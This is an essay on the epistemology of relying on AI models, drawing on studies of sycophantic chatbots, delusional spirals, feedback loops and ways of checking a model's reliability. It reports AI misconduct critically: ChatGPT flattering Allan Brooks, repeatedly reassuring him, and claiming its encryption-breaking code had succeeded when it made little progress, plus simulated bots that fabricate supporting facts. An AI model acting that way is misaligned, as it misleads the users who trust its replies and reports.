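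Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) did study conversations in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. They object that agreement protocols treat the person and the AI as equals, although only the person is responsible for the decision and can choose when to stop. In their method, the person and the AI each give a list of possible answers in every round, along with any messages they like. The user sets two limits on how often the AI's list may omit the right answer, one for cases where the person's list contained it and one for cases where the person had missed it.

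A program adjusts the AI's lists as the correct answers come in, and keeps to both limits without requiring any assumptions about how people behave. Noorani and colleagues tried this on simulated medical cases and with online volunteers or paid workers solving picture puzzles. Tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. That is encouraging, but the limits apply only to the AI's lists, so a person can still pick a wrong answer when the right one is listed.

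### What a good record is evidence of

A patient may want to know whether to accept a diagnosis that a doctor reached with an AI system's help. Ferrario and colleagues suggest treating past complementarity as one sign that the doctor and the system together form a reliable process. On their reliabilist view, the reliability of that process justifies the patient's belief.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If the system never makes mistakes, no team can beat it, but a doctor who always follows it is perfectly reliable. A doctor who is right 40 per cent of the time and a system that is right 45 per cent of the time might together be right 50 per cent of the time. They would show complementarity but still be wrong in half of all cases. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore also look at whether the method suits the task,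 how the doctors were trained, and who monitors the results when the system changes. They want researchers to report both the size of the gain and the extra checking it required, since a small improvement may not justify a lot of extra checking.

This gives complementarity about the right importance. Researchers can measure it only once they know the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust herself or the system about the patient in front of her. Even if the team does better on average, it may do worse than the doctor alone for some groups of patients.

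### Negotiating premises instead of answers

For many decisions, the correct answer arrives late or never, so nobody can compile such a record. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes that the user and the AI should then negotiate over premises instead of answers. A separate program would list the premises that a decision depends on, with the evidence for each, and mark each premise as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The user would decide how much evidence a premise needs before it counts as committed. The program would block a decision until all its premises are committed, unless the user overrides the block and accepts a recorded risk.

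In Jain's example, a physics student scores 85 per cent on drills about Newton's third law. His teacher is about to move on to harder material, on the premise that high drill scores show understanding. But in class the student can't explain the law or apply it to swimming, which calls that premise into question. The AI assistant then suggests a short test in which the student has to explain the law and use it in an unfamiliar case. The student can't justify what he is doing, so the teacher goes back to explaining the idea.

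The gardener's decision to spread Epsom salts depends on the premise that nothing else explains the yellowing better. Neither she nor the model stated that premise that evening. If they had listed it, she would have had to look for evidence of other causes, perhaps by checking the soil around the water butt or cutting through a stem.

Jain reports no experiment but makes testable predictions. People using such a system should reach equally good decisions faster than people using an assistant that just gives answers, and should make fewer mistakes about when to accept the system's advice. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of the premises. If neither the gardener nor the model had thought of other causes, the list would have looked complete without them. She could also have set her standard of evidence so low that the model's agreement was enough to commit the diagnosis.

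## What happens to beliefs when user and model only confirm each other

If the gardener never mentions the water butt and no reply mentions waterlogging, the conversation contains no evidence that could count against the magnesium explanation, but her confidence can still rise with every reply. Researchers have worked out how far this can go, using mathematical models, experiments and transcripts from people who became convinced of things that hardly anyone else would believe.

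### Evidence made to fit the guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats a flattering model as a source of biased samples. A user forms a guess from some initial evidence and tells the model. The model then gives her an example of the kind she would expect if her guess were true. She updates her beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. Her only mistake is to treat the example as a fresh sample from the world, which she can do without being stubborn or careless.

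Suppose 100 gardeners have yellowing tomatoes, and each gives a magnesium shortage a probability of 0.6 and waterlogging 0.4. If they name causes in proportion to their beliefs, 60 ask about magnesium and 40 about waterlogging. Each reply contains one fact. The gardeners think a fact will favour magnesium with probability 0.8 if magnesium is the cause and 0.2 if waterlogging is. The model supplies facts at exactly these rates, but according to the cause each gardener named. So about 48 of the first group and 8 of the second receive a fact that favours magnesium, and the other 44 gardeners receive one that favours waterlogging. Their new probabilities for magnesium are:

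after a fact favouring magnesium: 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.56 = 0.86

after a fact favouring waterlogging: 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.44 = 0.27

average: 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27 = 0.60

The average hasn't moved. The general proof works by the same cancellation. Write *P*(*h*) for the probability of a hypothesis and *P*(*d*) for the probability of a fact. Averaging the updated belief over all the facts a user might receive gives:

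Σ *P*(*d*) × [*P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) ÷ *P*(*d*)] = *P*(*h*)

The *P*(*d*) inside the brackets is how probable the user finds the fact, and the one outside is how often the model supplies it. The two are equal because the user's guesses follow the user's beliefs and the model's facts follow those guesses. The formula has no term for the real condition of the plants.

Individual gardeners change their minds, though. One who keeps asking about magnesium gets facts in its favour about four times in five. If eight of her first ten favour it, her odds go from 1.5 to one to more than 6,000 to one. Eventually about 60 gardeners are almost certain of magnesium and 40 of waterlogging, and the average probability they give magnesium is still 0.6. An impartial source would have brought all 100 to the real cause. Each gardener treats a supporting fact as if its likelihood ratio were 4, but the ratio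 is really 1, because the model was equally likely to supply that fact whatever was wrong with the plants.

The result about the average depends on people naming causes in proportion to their beliefs. If everyone named the cause they currently thought likelier, all 100 would begin by asking about magnesium, but about 20 would receive a fact favouring waterlogging and ask about that next. In the end about 80 would be almost certain of magnesium and 20 of waterlogging, so the average belief in magnesium would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, again regardless of what was actually wrong with the plants.

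### Guessing a rule about numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two". In their version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. The 557 online participants each talked to one of five versions of an assistant built on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2, 4, 6, and the assistant supplied the other two.

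| Version of the assistant | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the rule but broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming assistant and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming assistant and by 56.8 with random sequences. Most people in the random group never found the rule, but they learned that their first guess was wrong.

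The gap between the default assistant and random sequences is large and statistically clear, although Batista and Griffiths had not preregistered this comparison. The confirming and disconfirming versions did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule, so the experiment doesn't establish that confirming sequences hinder discovery more than disconfirming ones do. The default version did no better than either. It did worse than the disconfirming version, but that difference only just reached significance on a one-sided test.

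The default and confirming versions did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths call them equivalent, but their test for discovery allowed a gap of up to 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default version's success rate. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. Even if all the random group's dropouts had failed to find the rule, about 25 per cent of the group would still have found it.

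Every example shown to the confirming group fit the rule. A participant who guessed "going up by two" might see 8, 10, 12. If the assistant had picked that sequence at random from all even sequences, it would have been good evidence for the guess, because few even sequences go up by two. But the assistant picked it to match the guess, so the match wasn't good evidence that the guess was right.

### A perfect reasoner and a flattering bot

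Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. Their user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50 per cent for each. In the simulations the first claim is true. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the two opinions, choosing at random in proportion to her current beliefs.
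2. The bot privately looks at two new facts. Each favours the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. Some of the time it flatters, choosing whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even a false report. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it correctly.
4. The user updates her beliefs perfectly, and the next round begins.

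Chandra and colleagues varied how often the bot flatters, from never to always in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99 per cent confident of the false claim. They then repeated the experiment with a bot that could report only true facts, with a user who knew that the bot might flatter but not how often, and with both changes together.

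| | User assumes the bot is impartial | User knows the bot may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may fabricate | Spirals rise with flattery, to half of all conversations when it always flatters | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial bot when it flatters 10 to 50 per cent of the time |
| Bot reports only true facts | Fewer than with fabrication, but more than with an impartial bot even at 10 per cent flattery | Fewer than with a trusting user, but more than with an impartial bot from 20 per cent flattery |

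With an impartial bot, spirals almost never happen. When the bot fabricates and always flatters, the user receives no information about the world and becomes certain of whichever opinion she stated first. A bot that fabricated at random also misled trusting users, but at every setting it did so less often than the flattering bot, because its errors did not depend on their opinions.

A user who knows about flattery fares better with an extreme flatterer than with a moderate one. If the bot agrees with everything, she soon notices and stops learning from it, but a bot that flatters occasionally still seems worth listening to. She also fares worse when the bot flatters her with selected facts than when it makes things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected facts leave fewer statistical traces.

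### How true statements mislead

Selected truths can mislead because the facts a user hears depend on how the bot chose them as well as on the world. Suppose a user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the bot has two true facts to choose from and wants to flatter her. It will report a fact suggesting danger if either one does, which happens 64 per cent of the time even though vaccines are safe. An impartial bot would do so 40 per cent of the time.

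The trusting user gives every report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is 3/5 divided by 2/5. This is too high for a report that agrees with her, because the bot would find an agreeing fact 84 per cent of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 64 per cent of the time if they were safe, a ratio of about 1.3. The bot disagrees only when both facts point the other way, which has a probability of 0.36 if vaccines are safe and 0.16 if they are dangerous, so she should give a disagreeing report a ratio of 2.25. As in the earlier example of a model that copies the user, disagreement is rarer than agreement and is stronger evidence. A lead of only twelve facts makes a trusting user 99 per cent sure, and while she keeps voicing the false opinion, an always-flattering bot gives her about 28 more supporting facts than opposing ones in every 100.

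The "ideal Bayesians" in the title calculate perfectly, but the trusting user starts from a false belief about her source. The informed user correctly understands how the bot works, and probability theory limits how often she can go wrong. Someone who is 99 per cent sure for good reasons is mistaken about one time in a hundred, so the informed user's rate of catastrophic spirals, averaged over all the levels of flattery she thought possible, can't exceed about 1 per cent. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining increases are small, but point out that a small fraction of a billion users is a lot of people.

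If the trusting user has good reason to think the bot is impartial, an internalist can say her false belief is justified, like the beliefs of the deceiving demon's victim. A reliabilist will say it isn't, because the process that produced it so often leads to false beliefs.

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. Three weeks later he believed he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times report, reconstructs the conversation from his transcript. Over 21 days and 300 hours, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced more than a million.

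The conversation turned when Brooks remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Brooks had not finished high school and was sceptical. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and every reply reassured him. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption and reported success even though they made little progress.

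Brooks then wrote to security experts and government agencies. Only one person answered, a mathematician who asked for evidence. The lack of replies should have counted against the theory, but ChatGPT responded that people were silent because the findings were so serious. His best friend also came to believe in the discovery, but what he knew about it came from Brooks.

Brooks looked for outside support, but most of what he found came from within the conversation. The 50 reality checks were further turns in it, and he learned the results of the encryption test only from the chatbot that had supposedly run it. According to Michigan Public (2026), he began to lose his certainty when nobody replied to him. He then described the whole story to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". When he confronted ChatGPT with this, it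 eventually said that the discovery wasn't real. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI.

The journalists tested whether a better model would have helped Brooks. They gave parts of his conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and had each write the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both models went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had helped Brooks because he started a new conversation and stated the whole claim at once. It did not check any mathematics, but it judged how likely such a claim was in the first place, which weeks of small steps had hidden.

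The case can't show that conversation alone was enough to cause Brooks's beliefs. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was a factor. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### Errors that grow without flattery

A machine can strengthen an error without any information about what the user thinks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people glanced at groups of twelve faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled 65 per cent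 of the groups "sad".

New participants then judged each group of faces before seeing the classifier's answer. They answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before any sessions with the classifier, 56.3 per cent over the sessions with it, and 61.4 per cent in the last block. Because they answered before seeing the classifier's answer, they had learned to judge the faces as it did rather than copying it. People who saw other people's answers showed no such increase.

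How far people drifted depended on who they thought was answering, as well as on the answers. They drifted less when Glickman and Sharot told them the classifier was a person, but they also drifted when told that another person's answers came from an AI. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's judgements more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

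The classifier exaggerated the bias because the training answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on almost correct answers with a 3 per cent tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3 per cent. When they gave it random answers with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. It was a small image classifier, not a language model, and each group of people took part only once. Nobody retrained the classifier on the last group's answers, so the experiment shows each step of a feedback loop but not what happens when the loop repeats many times.

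Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled repeated exchanges between people and an AI in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, each with random errors, and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and broadcasts the result. Everyone treats the broadcast as independent information, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from these new beliefs, and the double counting continues.

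The outcome depends on how many people there are and how much they and the AI trust each other. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions by:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is less than 1, old errors fade and everyone approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new measurements come in, and the group becomes very confident in a false value. With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people usually give less weight to a large group's opinion, so large populations don't automatically meet the condition. With one person and one AI, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other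 more than itself. Brooks may well have met this condition by the second week.

The real-world evidence for lock-in is much weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a public collection of more than 800,000 ChatGPT conversations and measured how varied the users' ideas were. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Variety tended to turn downwards when OpenAI replaced a model with a newer version. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call this early evidence. Variety can also fall because people learn the truth and come to agree, so a loss of variety doesn't show that their beliefs are false.

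### How common spirals are

Nobody knows how many people have had an experience like Brooks's. Chandra and colleagues cite a support organisation that had documented almost 300 cases, and *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports, but neither number is a rate.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The second figure is probably too low, because people rarely come back to a chat to report what they did next. Both figures count conversations rather than people, and one person whose beliefs are becoming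 distorted may have hundreds of conversations.

Claude most often distorted things by flattering users with confirmation, ahead of inventing facts, and most of the patterns Sharma and colleagues found grew worse as the conversation went on. Both findings fit the formal models. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, so developers who train a model on such ratings may encourage the problem.

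The best source on what happens inside a delusional spiral is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm and finds signs of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. These people volunteered because something had gone wrong, so the figure applies only to conversations like theirs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses similar logs and finds that a model in which user and chatbot influence each other fits them much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. This supports the idea of a loop, though a good fit doesn't prove causation.

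Most of those conversations were with GPT-4o, and newer assistants behave differently. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed some of the worst passages to other models and had each write the next reply. The rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, was 86.2 per cent in the original replies and 15.6 per cent in GPT-5.4's. This gap overstates the improvement, because the passages were chosen for their bad original replies. When GPT-4o was run again on the same passages, its rate was only 50.3 per cent, so the fairer comparison is between 50.3 and 15.6 per cent.

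Progress has also been uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1 per cent, worse than GPT-4o. Adding 100 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate by about four percentage points. The test can't show where a whole conversation with a newer model would have led, because the earlier replies all came from the original chatbot. A newer model might have objected in the first hour and prevented what followed.

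### Whether coherentism survives

Philosophers usually make the isolation objection with invented cases, but Brooks actually held his beliefs, and for three weeks they did well by BonJour's criteria. They supported one another, and ChatGPT explained any anomaly that turned up. BonJour could answer that his criteria apply over the long run, and that Brooks's beliefs did stop cohering once they had to accommodate the silence and Gemini's verdict. That is true, but it would not have helped Brooks much in the second week, when his beliefs still cohered.

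The mathematical results are harder to answer. Among the 100 gardeners, some end up certain that the cause is magnesium and others that it is waterlogging. The two sets of beliefs can be equally coherent, and nothing within either shows which is right. So the coherence a conversation produces can't be enough to make its conclusion probable.

A coherentist who also requires observation can accept all this. When the bot always fabricates, the user has no observations of the matter, so the theory doesn't count her belief as justified. But this answer depends on how one reads BonJour's Observation Requirement, which Haack found ambiguous. If the user only has to believe that the replies pass on observations, a trusting user meets the requirement and still spirals. If the observations must be real, the requirement excludes the fabricating bot but not the truthful one, which passes on a real fact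 in every round.

The requirement must therefore cover how observations reach the believer. Either they must reach her regardless of what she already thinks, as the random number sequences did, or she must allow for how someone selected them. A coherentist can add this without giving up much, because a belief about how the facts were selected is one more belief in the system. That belief is what protected the informed user. The believer must also keep giving the observations enough weight. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, people who trust the broadcast too much end up wrong even though they go on measuring correctly forever.

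The other theories need similar repairs. A foundationalist who thinks people may accept testimony by default has to explain what went wrong for the trusting user, who accepted only true statements from a source she had no reason to doubt. An infinitist has to explain why 100 rounds of new reasons left her worse off.

The gardener made only one real observation that evening, when she looked at the lower leaves because a reply had directed her to them. If she had first walked along the bed and noted which plants were yellow, she would have had to mention the ones beside the water butt.

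## What an outside check must do to end the regress

Suppose the gardener sends some leaves to a laboratory to have their magnesium measured. She has to trust the laboratory, just as she had to trust the model, so a sceptic can ask why she may stop at the laboratory but not at the model. The three theories and the objections to them suggest five conditions that a good stopping place should meet, though none of the philosophers discussed here proposes the list in this form.

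| Condition | Who has most reason to want it |
|---|---|
| The result would probably be different if the claim were false | Reliabilists, and anyone who reasons with probabilities |
| The conversation does not fix the result | Coherentists who want an answer to the isolation objection |
| Something besides the model's word supports the check's reliability | Coherentists and internalist foundationalists |
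| The check tests the claim that the person actually makes | All three positions |
| People can question the result when they have a specific doubt | Infinitists and moderate foundationalists |

Suppose the laboratory reports low magnesium for 95 per cent of plants that are short of it and 5 per cent of plants that aren't. A low result then multiplies the odds of a shortage by 19. In the earlier example, the probability of a shortage was 0.53 after the gardener looked at the leaves herself. A low result would raise it to 0.96, whereas agreement from a model that copied her 60 per cent of the time raised it only to 0.59.

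Her conversation doesn't affect the laboratory's equipment, but it could affect which leaves she chooses to send. After an evening discussing magnesium, she might pick the ones that best match the description of a shortage. Taking leaves from every third plant would avoid this. The conversation could also affect how she interprets the results, if she pastes the report into it and asks whether the numbers confirm her diagnosis.

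BonJour and internalist foundationalists would want her to have some reason to trust the laboratory. She can easily find one, because laboratories test samples whose contents they already know and compare their results with those of other laboratories. Reliabilists don't require such a reason, but she still has to choose a check, and she can't choose a reliable one without some sign of which ones are.

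The leaf test is a good test of whether the plants lack magnesium, but the gardener also believes that rain and potassium feed caused the shortage and that Epsom salts will cure it. Waterlogged roots take up nutrients poorly, so the plants beside the water butt could be short of magnesium in soil that contains plenty. If half of all waterlogged plants gave a low result, it would favour her explanation over waterlogging by a ratio of only 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9. She would do better to test the soil, or to fix the leak and see whether the plants recover.

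Laboratories also make mistakes. If the report described her sample as oak leaves, she would have good reason to ask whether someone had mixed up two envelopes. The test therefore ends the regress only provisionally, until someone has a specific objection like this one. That won't satisfy Agrippa's sceptic, but it is as much as moderate foundationalists claim for perception.

### Twenty correct answers

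A user can easily gather evidence of a model's reliability that is supported only by the model's own answers. Suppose she asks a model twenty questions about plants and believes every answer. One answer is that frost kills basil. Since she now believes that frost kills basil, she counts the answer as correct. She does the same with the other answers, records twenty successes, and concludes that the model is reliable.

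In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described the same reasoning, which he called bootstrapping, with an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells. Roxanne believes whatever her car's petrol gauge indicates, without knowing how reliable it is. She sees it read "full", believes that the tank is full, and infers from the two that the reading is correct. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever checking the tank.

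He meant it as an objection to reliabilism. If the gauge is reliable, a reliabilist has to say that Roxanne's belief about the tank is justified. Her eyesight and reasoning are reliable too, so her conclusion seems justified as well. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem of "easy knowledge" also affects other theories, including any that let a source provide knowledge before a person knows the source is reliable. Coherentists may say that a person gains both pieces of knowledge together, once their whole system of beliefs is coherent enough. But James Van Cleve points out that Roxanne could then reason exactly as before and gain her knowledge just as easily.

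The procedure is flawed because it is what Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls a "no-lose investigation": it could support the claim that the gauge is reliable but could never count against it. In Titelbaum's example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. Even if all the stories are true, the king learns nothing from them, because he would have heard similar stories if the jester had had no conquests.

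The user with twenty answers is in the king's position. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 0.36 probability of getting all twenty right, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time has a probability of about 0.012. If she had checked the answers against a good textbook, a perfect score would have favoured the better model by about 31 to 1. Her own procedure gives twenty out of twenty with either model, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the score does not help her tell which model she has.

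Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, thinks the mistake comes earlier. On this view, people shouldn't trust a questionable source about anything, so asking it about itself is not especially bad. The user therefore wasn't justified in believing that frost kills basil if the model's answer was all she had to go on. Philosophers who accept testimony by default can't say this, so they have to explain how all twenty beliefs could be justified when the conclusion is not. Barnett's diagnosis suits language models well, since the arguments for default trust are about people.

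Some reasoning of this kind is useful, and *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that philosophers need only restrict it, not ban it. For example, if some of the twenty questions overlapped, a model that guessed at random would probably contradict itself, and the user could notice this without a textbook. But she wouldn't notice if the model made the same mistake every time.

### Whether anyone can avoid circularity

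The user could reply that people rely on their senses in the same way. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) discusses how to check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person can look, but that uses sight again. A camera could take a photograph, but somebody has to look at it. Alston also considers the argument that perception must be reliable because it helps people make successful predictions, and replies that people have to look to see whether a prediction came true.

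Alston calls a source "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from it. Such an argument is epistemically circular, but Alston thought it could still justify its conclusion. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that sight is reliable, they can use what they have seen as evidence that it is.

He was never entirely comfortable with this. In 1993 he admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could argue for the ball's reliability in the same way, so the argument offers "a stone instead of bread" to people who want to know which sources to trust. But the alternative looks worse. If a person had to know that a source was reliable before learning anything from it, she would need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on until she ran out of sources.

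So some circularity is probably unavoidable for perception, memory and reasoning. That doesn't excuse the user with twenty answers from checking them, because a model is not a basic source of knowledge about plants. She can look in a textbook or leave a pot of basil out in the frost. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* would make such comparisons part of justification. It adds a condition to reliabilism, that a person's way of forming beliefs must fit well enough with her other ways. Crystal-ball gazing fails this condition because the events it predicts don't happen. Checking all one's methods against each other is still circular, but any one of them can fail the check.

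A model could come close to being a basic source for someone who used it for everything. If she asked it to summarise the textbook and interpret the laboratory report, and never read either herself, she would have few beliefs left to check it against.

### Asking again and asking how sure

Users often try to check a model using only its own answers. One method is to ask the same question several times, on the theory that the answers will vary if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. When the larger version got the same ten-option question wrong twice, the two answers matched 59 per cent of the time without reasoning and 77 per cent with it. Reasoning also made wrong answers more alike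 in the other nine comparisons.

Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so majority voting remained useful on average. But a user who sees eight identical answers can't tell whether they are correct or repeat the same mistake. Althoubi cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the hard science questions where more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed. That model is old and students submitted the runs, so the exact figure matters less than the finding that answers can agree closely and still often be wrong.

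Consistency may even be a bad sign when choosing between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts with how prone they were to a set of known medical mistakes. Among models with similar benchmark scores, the more consistent ones were more prone to the mistakes. However, a single model's consistency on a concept did not predict where that model would go wrong.

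A user can also ask how sure the model is. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 62 per cent, but it solved only 9, or about 10 per cent.

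A mathematician could sensibly use the model's estimates to decide which problems to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of at least 75 per cent, and 5 of the other 70. But nobody could have known from the estimates alone that they were useful in this way. Khaitan and colleagues learned it by comparing them with computer-checked proofs.

The same stated confidence can also mean different things from different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98 per cent confidence but was right about 82 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and two models did better than the human tester. The meaning of stated confidence also depends on the task.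 When *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge an author's age, the stated confidence of five of them was no useful guide to whether they were right.

### Answers that survive rewording

A more thorough check changes the question. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc use four tiers of tests to produce a "reliance certificate". The table shows the tests applied to one of their examples, whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

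| Test | Example | Warrant if the recommendation changes here |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Use exactly the same words | None |
| Reword it without changing the decision | Ask which is worse | None |
| Narrow the case | Ask about engineering students | Conditional |
| Broaden or shift the case | Ask about high-school students | Basic |

A recommendation that never changes gets "strong" warrant. The certificate often differs from a model's stated confidence. Two models stated 100 per cent confidence when asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but their answers changed when Vardi and Sedoc repeated or reworded the question.

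They tried the certificate on seven models, using 100 everyday questions without an easily checked answer, and separately put each question to about 21 people. People tended to agree more on the questions where a model's recommendation had a stronger certificate. The correlation was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six, where it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59.

Human consensus is an imperfect standard, though. People split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, which suggests some didn't know. Models also learn from what people write, so a model could give a stable answer that most people share because both have picked up the same mistake. Vardi and Sedoc chose consensus as something warrant should correlate with, and don't present it as proof that a recommendation is correct.

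Vardi and Sedoc have somewhat better evidence from 30 questions whose preferred answers experts had named in advance. Whenever a model's recommendation passed the repetition and rewording tests, it matched the experts' choice. So stable recommendations can also be good ones, at least on questions written to have a clear answer. But they acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for everything, and that more testing of the same kind wouldn't expose its systematic errors.

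These tests are therefore more useful when a model fails them. If a recommendation changes when someone swaps the order of the options, the user has a good reason not to rely on it. If it never changes, she has ruled out one kind of unreliability but has only weak evidence that the recommendation is right. The gardener could reword her question ten ways and get the answer "magnesium" every time, even if her plants had plenty of it, because every answer would rest on the same description of the leaves.

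### When a record carries over

Scoring a model against known results is different because the answers come from outside the model and it can get them wrong. The gardener could collect descriptions of twenty ailing plants that a laboratory had already diagnosed, ask the model about each without suggesting a cause, and count how many it got right. A good score would give her a reason to trust its next diagnosis without relying on prior trust in the model. She could then reasonably stop at that diagnosis for a minor decision, although she would still learn more about her own plants from a leaf test.

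Twenty is too few for a perfect score to rule out frequent errors. A model that is wrong one time in seven would still get all twenty right about 5 per cent of the time.

It is harder to decide which new questions the record covers. Alston thinks a good record is strong evidence of reliability in the situations where a source normally works. The gardener's record would therefore be the strongest evidence for the model's diagnoses of plants like the ones she tested. If they all had textbook symptoms, it would be weaker evidence for its diagnosis of a plant with two problems at once. It would also be weaker evidence if she went back to naming a cause in her question, or if the developer replaced the model. And if the test cases came from a website in the training text, the model might have learned those answers and still be poor at diagnosing new plants.

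Her belief that a new case is similar enough to the old ones also needs support, so the record leaves some questions open. But she can answer specific doubts about the similarity, for instance by including some plants with two problems in the test.

### Questions without an answer key

No experiment can show whether it is wrong for the gardener to buy compost made from peat, which stores carbon that escapes when people dig it up. She also can't wait fifty years to find out whether summers will be too dry for tomatoes by then. She can still check parts of both questions. Scientists have measured how much carbon peat releases, and they can compare old climate projections with the weather that followed. The rest is a moral judgement about peat and a long extrapolation about summers.

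A foundationalist can let her end the regress at a moral belief that seems right on careful reflection, such as the belief that doing serious damage for a trivial benefit is wrong. The belief has to seem right to her, so finding it in a reply is not enough. But other thoughtful people may find a conflicting belief just as obvious. Foundationalists are stricter about the forecast, because nobody has direct access to the future. Her justification has to come from present evidence and the track record of the methods scientists use to project that evidence forward.

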